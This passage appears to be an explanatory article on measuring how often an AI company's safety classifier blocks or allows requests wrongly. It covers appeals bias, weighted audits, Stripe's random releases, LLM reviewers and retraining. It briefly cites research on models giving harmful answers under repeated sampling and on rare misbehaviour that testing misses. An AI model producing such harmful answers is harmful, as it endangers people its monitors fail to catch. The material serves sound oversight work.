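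In the skewed scenario, business accounts make up 40% of blocks but 78% of reversals, which is 1.96 times their share of blocks. If the company assumes that no group produces more than 1.2 times the average number of reversals per wrong block, the error rate for business accounts must be at least 1.63 times the average. The true figure is 1.67, so the method works well here, though it can't estimate the overall error rate.

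The test runs after every new report, with thresholds that keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level, which was 10% in the experiments. The researchers applied it to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination in the United States. One version, set to detect groups over-represented by more than a factor of two, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

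They also simulated complaints from about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage, to find groups in which the lenders had turned down unusually many people with healthy finances. With β set at 1.2, the same version of the test first flagged a group after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained. The flagged groups had about 1.7 times the average rate of such refusals. With β at 1.8, the test usually needed thousands of reports.

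| Who was most likely to complain | Reports before the first alarm (β = 1.2) | Flagged group's rate of harm, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 |
| People with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |

The test detects only groups that complain a lot, so it misses groups that are harmed but don't complain. In the running example, the automated programs have the highest error rate, at 50%, but would never trigger an alarm.

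### What each method needs

The last column of the table gives each method's result for the 10,000 blocks with skewed appeals, where the true error rate is 18%.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Among similar cases, being in the right doesn't affect who appeals, and some people of every kind appeal | Reviewed appeals and recorded facts about all blocks | 39% |
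| Doubly robust estimation | The same, and at least one of the two models is correct | The same | 39% |
| Sensitivity analysis | Wrongly blocked users are 2 to 8 times as likely to appeal | The overturn rate | 10–30% |
| Heckman model | Unrecorded factors follow a joint bell curve | Appeals under randomly assigned button designs | 18% |
| Instrument, exact formula | Nothing unrecorded links the response to the button with the truth | The same | 40% |
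| Instrument, range | The button affects only who appeals | The same | 9–89% |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | All wrongly blocked users are equally likely to appeal | Successful appeals and a set of blocks that were certainly wrong | 15% |
| Chang and Wiens | Recorded facts explain who gets a label | Labels for some cases, and facts that affect labelling but not the truth | A ranking, unreliable here |
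| Expert consistency | Experts who agree are right | Decisions by several experts on the unlabelled kinds of case | None without such decisions |
| Liu, Molinari and Velez | Both kinds of label exist for every kind of case | Labels for some cases, and each person's group | No sure gain from releasing either account type |
| Duplicate reports | Witnesses report independently | Times of repeated reports about the same incident | Unusable, as each block has one witness |
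| Dai and colleagues | A limit on how much more any group reports | Each group's share of reports and of all cases | Flags business accounts |

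## Collecting the labels that appeals leave out

The statistical corrections all rely on a guess about how many unappealed blocks were wrong. A company can estimate that number by having reviewers read some of those blocks. In the example with skewed appeals, users appealed 2,000 of 10,000 blocks, leaving 8,000. Suppose reviewers read 400 of those 8,000, chosen at random, and find that 44 were wrong. Each of the 400 represents 20 blocks, so about 880 unappealed blocks were wrong. Adding the 920 blocks that reviewers overturned on appeal gives about 1,800 wrong blocks out of 10,000, which matches the true error rate of 18%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 20%, whereas with the appeals alone the error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 89%.

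A lender such as Monedo has to lend the money to find out whether an applicant will repay. But a reviewer can often judge a blocked request without releasing an answer, as the government's doctors did when they judged Medicare Advantage denials from patients' files.

### When reading the request is not enough

A reviewer can't tell whether a question came from a toxicologist or a poisoner, even by reading it carefully. The company could avoid the problem by writing a rule that doesn't depend on intent, such as allowing the question only from verified laboratories. Reviewers could apply that rule consistently, but their labels would then show whether the classifier followed the rule, not whether anyone was in danger.

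Other labels depend on later events. A reviewer can decide whether a banned user broke the rules, but not whether that user would break them again.

When the classifier blocks a request before the model replies, there is also no answer to review. The company can generate one in a closed environment, but a single answer may not be typical. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling eventually produced a harmful answer to significantly more queries than a single attempt did. Repeated sampling takes too many attempts at scale, so the researchers sample from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer to correct for the difference. If an answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming from the real model and a 1 in 10 chance of coming from the second model, its weight is 1/10,000. This method estimates how likely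 the real model is to give a harmful answer to a given request, but not how often users send that request.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies the lender's version of the problem. A learner sees one apple after another and either tastes it or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. If it wrongly predicts that green apples are rotten, it will throw them all away and never get the feedback that would correct the error.

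The usual remedy is to taste a random share s of the apples that the learner would otherwise throw away. Over T apples, this means tasting at most sT rotten ones. Suppose the learner would need K corrections to stop throwing away good apples. It notices only a share s of these mistakes, so it makes about 1/s of them for each correction. The total cost is at most about

sT + K/s

This is lowest when s = √(K/T), which gives 2√(TK). With 10,000 apples and 4 corrections, the learner should taste 2% of its rejects and can expect at most about 400 mistakes. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same bound plus the number of rotten apples that even a learner with full feedback would taste by mistake.

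The bound only doubles when the number of apples quadruples, so mistakes become a smaller share of decisions. How fast mistakes accumulate depends on what the learner has to find out. If only one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste every apple until it makes one mistake, then avoid that kind. If only one kind is good and there are infinitely many kinds, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of T.

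Reviewing a correctly blocked request costs much less than making a bad loan, so an AI company can afford to check a larger share of its rejections than a lender can.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* describes a widely applicable method that lets the learner choose without randomness, which might suit an organisation that doesn't want chance to decide who gets a loan. But random selection also gives every case a known probability of getting a label. A fixed rule gives each case a probability of 0 or 1, so it can't supply the weights for an estimate of the overall error rate.

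*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007) examines the same problem in areas such as spam filtering. Users who never check their spam folder can report spam in their inbox, but not genuine email that the filter hid. A simple learner such as the perceptron changes only after a known mistake, so each correction makes it stricter. Sculley found that one-sided feedback can severely impair this kind of learner, and that the apple tasting remedy may request more labels than necessary. Learners that also adjust after correct but close decisions did well without modification, probably because a genuine email that only just reaches the inbox makes them more lenient towards similar messages.

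Training a classifier only on successful appeals would make it too lenient. Including unsuccessful appeals can help correct this, because they include close cases that the classifier got right.

### When a label is worth its cost

Suppose a lender gains 0.2 units when a borrower repays and loses 0.8 when one defaults, so it breaks even if 80% repay. A new group of applicants repays either 95% or 55% of the time, and the lender considers both equally likely. Each loan to the group loses 0.05 units on average. Making 20 loans would therefore lose 1 unit on average, but would probably show which rate is right. If the rate is 95%, the lender gains an average of 0.15 units on every later loan. With 100 later applicants and a 50% chance of the better rate, the information is worth about 7.5 units.

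Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best policy for a lender that cannot tell a group's members apart. If future gains count for less than present ones, the lender should be lenient at first and become stricter as it learns more about the group. Once the group's record falls below the current threshold, the lender stops accepting its members. It then gets no more labels, so it never starts again, even if the early borrowers were unlucky. If future gains count as much as present ones and the applicants never run out, the lender should always have some chance of accepting the next one.

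Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, points out that the stricter threshold is unfair to later applicants, who don't get the benefit of the doubt that earlier ones had. The model also assumes that a group's repayment rate never changes. An AI company can't make that assumption because attackers change how they phrase requests, which gives it a further reason to keep checking. Wei also extended the method to applicants with different recorded characteristics, and it did well on synthetic and real data.

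Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, apply similar reasoning to reviewers' time. They note that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or 4 million posts each. In their model, an AI decides whether to keep a post up and, separately, whether to send it to a person. It usually sends a post if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the AI exceeds the harm from delaying other reviews. But it also sends some posts because their labels would improve later decisions. These posts get priority, and only one can wait in the queue at a time so that they don't use up the reviewers' capacity. In simulations, this approach worked better than one that ignored the value of labels for later decisions. They assume that reviewers always judge correctly.

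### Stripe's random releases

Some labels exist only if a company lets the event they describe happen. The payments company Stripe scores each card payment for fraud and blocks the riskiest. When Stripe allows a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually disputes it within weeks or months, but nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent.

In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat said that retraining a year after the first model went into use produced a noticeably worse model, mainly because the old one had blocked much of the fraud that the new one needed to learn from. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, says such models start to "forget" how to detect fraud.

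Stripe solved this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, Stripe normally blocks payments that score above 50 but lets 5% of them through.

| Fraud score | Payments | Allowed | Fraud among those allowed | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

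The model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds (89%), and 80% of the payments it would block are fraudulent. Stripe uses the same weights to train the next model. It can also use the released payments to test any number of new models and thresholds, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions in use.

A uniform 5% release rate wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, so Manapat recommended releasing more payments near the threshold and very few with the highest fraud scores, perhaps 1 in 10,000. But each high-scoring payment released at that rate has a weight of 10,000, and Stripe's first performance charts jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day window. The method also requires independent cases, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat's solution was to release or block the whole payment session.

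Real fraud is much rarer than in the example. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, roughly 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Stripe would block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if Stripe caught every fraud, around half of its blocks would be mistakes.

For most blocked AI requests, random release would risk more harm than it does for blocked payments, and the company would learn less from it. A bad payment has a known maximum loss and usually leads to a dispute. A harmful answer about a pathogen could cause far greater damage, and the company might never hear about it. Random release makes more sense for minor account bans. A company could reinstate a random 5% of users banned for spam, watch whether they start spamming again, and ban them again if they do.

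### Auditing the traffic that was allowed

Harmful conversations that a classifier allowed don't have to be released before they can be labeled, but they are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 allowed conversations are harmful. A uniform sample of 10,000 will contain one harmful conversation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same difficulty at YouTube. To estimate a violation's prevalence to within 20%, the company needed roughly 100 violating videos in its sample, but uniform samples often contained no examples of the rarer violations. In the example, finding 100 harmful conversations would mean reading all one million.

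An imperfect risk score can still help. Suppose a score puts 80 of the 100 harmful conversations in the top 1%, a group of 10,000. The company reviews 5,000 conversations from this group and 5,000 of the other 990,000. Each reviewed conversation has a weight of 10,000/5,000, or 2, if it is from the top group, and 990,000/5,000, or 198, if it is not.

On average, the reviewers find 40 harmful conversations in the top group and 0.101 elsewhere. The expected estimate is

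40 × 2 + 0.101 × 198 = 80 + 20 = 100

The estimate is therefore unbiased, but it will probably be wrong in any single audit. In about 90% of audits, reviewers find nothing outside the top group, and the estimate is around 80. In most of the others, they find one case, and the estimate is around 278.

The usual formula for a confidence interval also fails when reviewers find no harmful conversations in one of the groups. With 40 in the top group and none elsewhere, it gives a range of about 63 to 97, which leaves out the true number. Finding 5,000 harmless conversations can't rule out a harmful share of 0.06%, or about 590 conversations, among the other 990,000. Liu warns that sampling by risk score makes this problem worse because it takes fewer conversations from the groups where harmful ones are already scarce.

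How the company should divide its reviews depends on its goal. To get the most accurate estimate, Liu derives a rule that makes each item's chance of selection proportional to the square root of the harmful share in its group. The typical error in the table is the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Design | Reviews in the top 1% | Reviews elsewhere | Harmful conversations found, on average | Typical error |
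|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 100 |
| Half and half | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 63 |
| Liu's square-root rule | 1,670 | 8,330 | 14 | 52 |

The half-and-half design supplies many more training examples, while the square-root rule measures the overall rate better. Neither measures the rate outside the top group well.

The square-root rule also requires estimating how many harmful cases each group contains. If earlier audits found none in a group, the company might set that group's share of the sample to zero and never look there again. Liu guards against this by reserving 10–50% of the sample for plain random selection. With 20% reserved, no case can have more than five times the weight it would get in a uniform sample.

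Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to harmful content. An image's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small minimum lets low-scoring images enter the sample too. The estimates were only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so the reports would have been a poor substitute. Pinterest keeps the figures for sensitive policies confidential.

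### Models as reviewers

Pinterest has a large language model label the sampled images. Dobi and colleagues say that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times as fast, with comparable quality. The lower cost makes a daily audit affordable. However, even a very accurate reviewer can skew an estimate of how common a rare harm is. When 0.1% of cases are harmful and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of its flags are wrong.

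In the half-and-half audit, harm is ten times rarer than that. A model that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce about five false alarms among the 5,000 reviews outside the top group. Each would count as 198 conversations, so together they would add 990 to the estimate of harmful conversations. False alarms in the top group would add about 10 more, and the company would estimate 1,100 when the true number is 100.

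If the company knows the reviewer's error rates, it can apply a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flags, and r is the share of harmful cases that it catches. With a measured rate of 0.11%, an f of 0.1% and an r of 100%, the formula gives the correct 0.01%. But if the company thought f was 0.11%, the corrected rate would be zero. The company would do better to have people reread every conversation the model flags, only about 50 in this audit. They would also need to check a random sample of the conversations the model passed, because rereading the flagged ones can't reveal harmful cases it missed.

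Pinterest tests its model on a "golden set" of examples that experts have labelled (*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, 2026). Hand-picked examples may be easier or harder than ordinary traffic, so Dobi and colleagues also estimate the error rates on a random part of the audit sample.

Human review is most useful on questions where the model is less reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that reviewing a larger share of the answers to those questions can reduce total human review by up to 12.9%, compared with reviewing the same share everywhere. That reduction occurs when the model predicts human ratings well on some questions and poorly on others.

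### Other sources of labels

Each source in the table fills a gap in the appeals data, but brings a bias of its own.

| Source | Gap it fills | Bias it adds | Main cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Known kinds of harm that nobody reports | Covers only what the writers imagine | Experts' time | Some realistic cases are dangerous to write |
| Outside testers | Failures that staff did not think of | Favours attacks that earn rewards or attention | Rewards and checking reports | Testers can't see private traffic |
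| Random review of unappealed blocks | Wrongly blocked people who stay silent | Reviewers' own mistakes | Reviewers' time | Staff read private requests uninvited |
| Easier appeals | People put off by effort or language | May attract more weak appeals | More cases to review | Doesn't reveal harm that the system allowed |
| Reports from non-users | Victims outside the conversation | Favours visible harm and organised groups | Tracing the conversation | The company may have deleted it |
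| Stronger models as reviewers | Cases that nobody complained about | Shared blind spots and false alarms | Computing and human checks | Can't read intent from identical text |

Planted cases are harmful or harmless requests that staff write and send through the system, so the company knows the correct label in advance. The company can use them to measure how often the classifier catches such requests, but not how common such requests are among real users. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the planted harmful requests, and it also catches 900 real ones. If real harmful requests are equally easy to catch, there were 1,000 in total and the classifier missed 100. If it catches only 60% of the real ones, it missed 600. Staff can also plant cases in the appeals queue to measure how often reviewers are wrong.

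Outside testers bring more variety, but even thousands of tests are few compared with ordinary use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it, yet it will happen about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. *PosteriorBench* tests methods that search for such behaviour more efficiently than repeated sampling. Testers can also search for it by choosing difficult prompts, but their success rate is then a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

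Making appeals easier is most useful when only some people face a barrier, because raising everyone's appeal rate by the same proportion leaves the overturn rate unchanged. Slovak speakers who get an English form face such a barrier. A report form that doesn't require an account or a link removes a barrier for people who have never used the system. But if a company deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't match a report to a conversation from two months ago.

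Privacy limits any audit. In the half-and-half design, reviewers would read about 9,960 harmless conversations to find 40 harmful ones. The company could remove names and let a model read first, but some business customers may not allow any review. Their conversations would have no chance of selection, and the company should state that its estimate excludes them. Otherwise it would be assuming that they are as safe as the conversations it can read.

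### A retraining procedure

A company could combine these sources as follows:

1. **Record why each label exists.** Staff save the source of the label, the case's probability of selection, the version of the rule and the reviewer's reason. They don't recalculate the probability later. If they drew a conversation from the top 1%, its weight is 2, even if a newer model would give it a low score. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, follows the same principle by permanently recording which group each item came from. It calculates rates for overall traffic only from the group sampled for that purpose.
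2. **Keep upheld appeals, and sort the reversals.** Staff exclude reversals that reflect mercy, a changed rule or a missed deadline rather than a wrong block.
3. **Sample both blocked and allowed traffic.** Every kind of case gets some chance of review, and part of each sample is plain random. Reviewers finish nearly all of the sample before anyone calculates a rate, because harmful cases may take longer to judge.
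4. **Train with the known weights.** The next table shows how this works for the 10,000 blocked requests. Planted cases and testers' findings have no natural weight, so staff decide how much influence to give them in training and leave them out of estimates of real traffic.
5. **Test on a separate random audit.** Staff don't train on these cases, and they keep all of a user's conversations on the same side of the split. The reviewers don't see whether anyone appealed.
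6. **Check what the new version changes.** Before release, staff run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and review a random sample of the cases where they disagree.

| Source of label | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Weight | Weighted wrong blocks | Weighted correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All appealed blocks | 920 | 1,080 | 1 | 920 | 1,080 |
| Random sample of unappealed blocks | 44 | 356 | 20 | 880 | 7,120 |
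| Total | 964 | 1,436 | – | 1,800 | 8,200 |

Weighting lowers the share of wrong blocks in the training examples from 40% to the correct 18%. Reviewers examined every appealed block, so each one represents only itself and has a weight of 1.

The audit in step 5 must include any appealed cases that come up in the random draw. Removing them to keep the test free of appeals would also remove many of the clearest mistakes, and the measured error rate would fall from 18% to 11%. Appeals must not affect which cases are selected or the verdicts on them.

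The test labels also need to be more accurate than those used for training. Cormack and Kołcz found that labels from users' feedback or outside reviewers contained more errors than the best spam filters made. A filter could still learn from these labels, but testing it against them gave misleading results. If a filter has an error rate of 0.1% and the test labels have an error rate of 1%, the filter's error rate will appear to be about 1.1%. Pinterest tests its model against the majority verdict of three human labels per case, which reduces random mistakes but not ones that all the reviewers share.

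Step 6 would have exposed the drift in the earlier biology example, because a random sample of 300 from the 8,500 newly allowed requests would contain about 14 of the 400 harmful ones.
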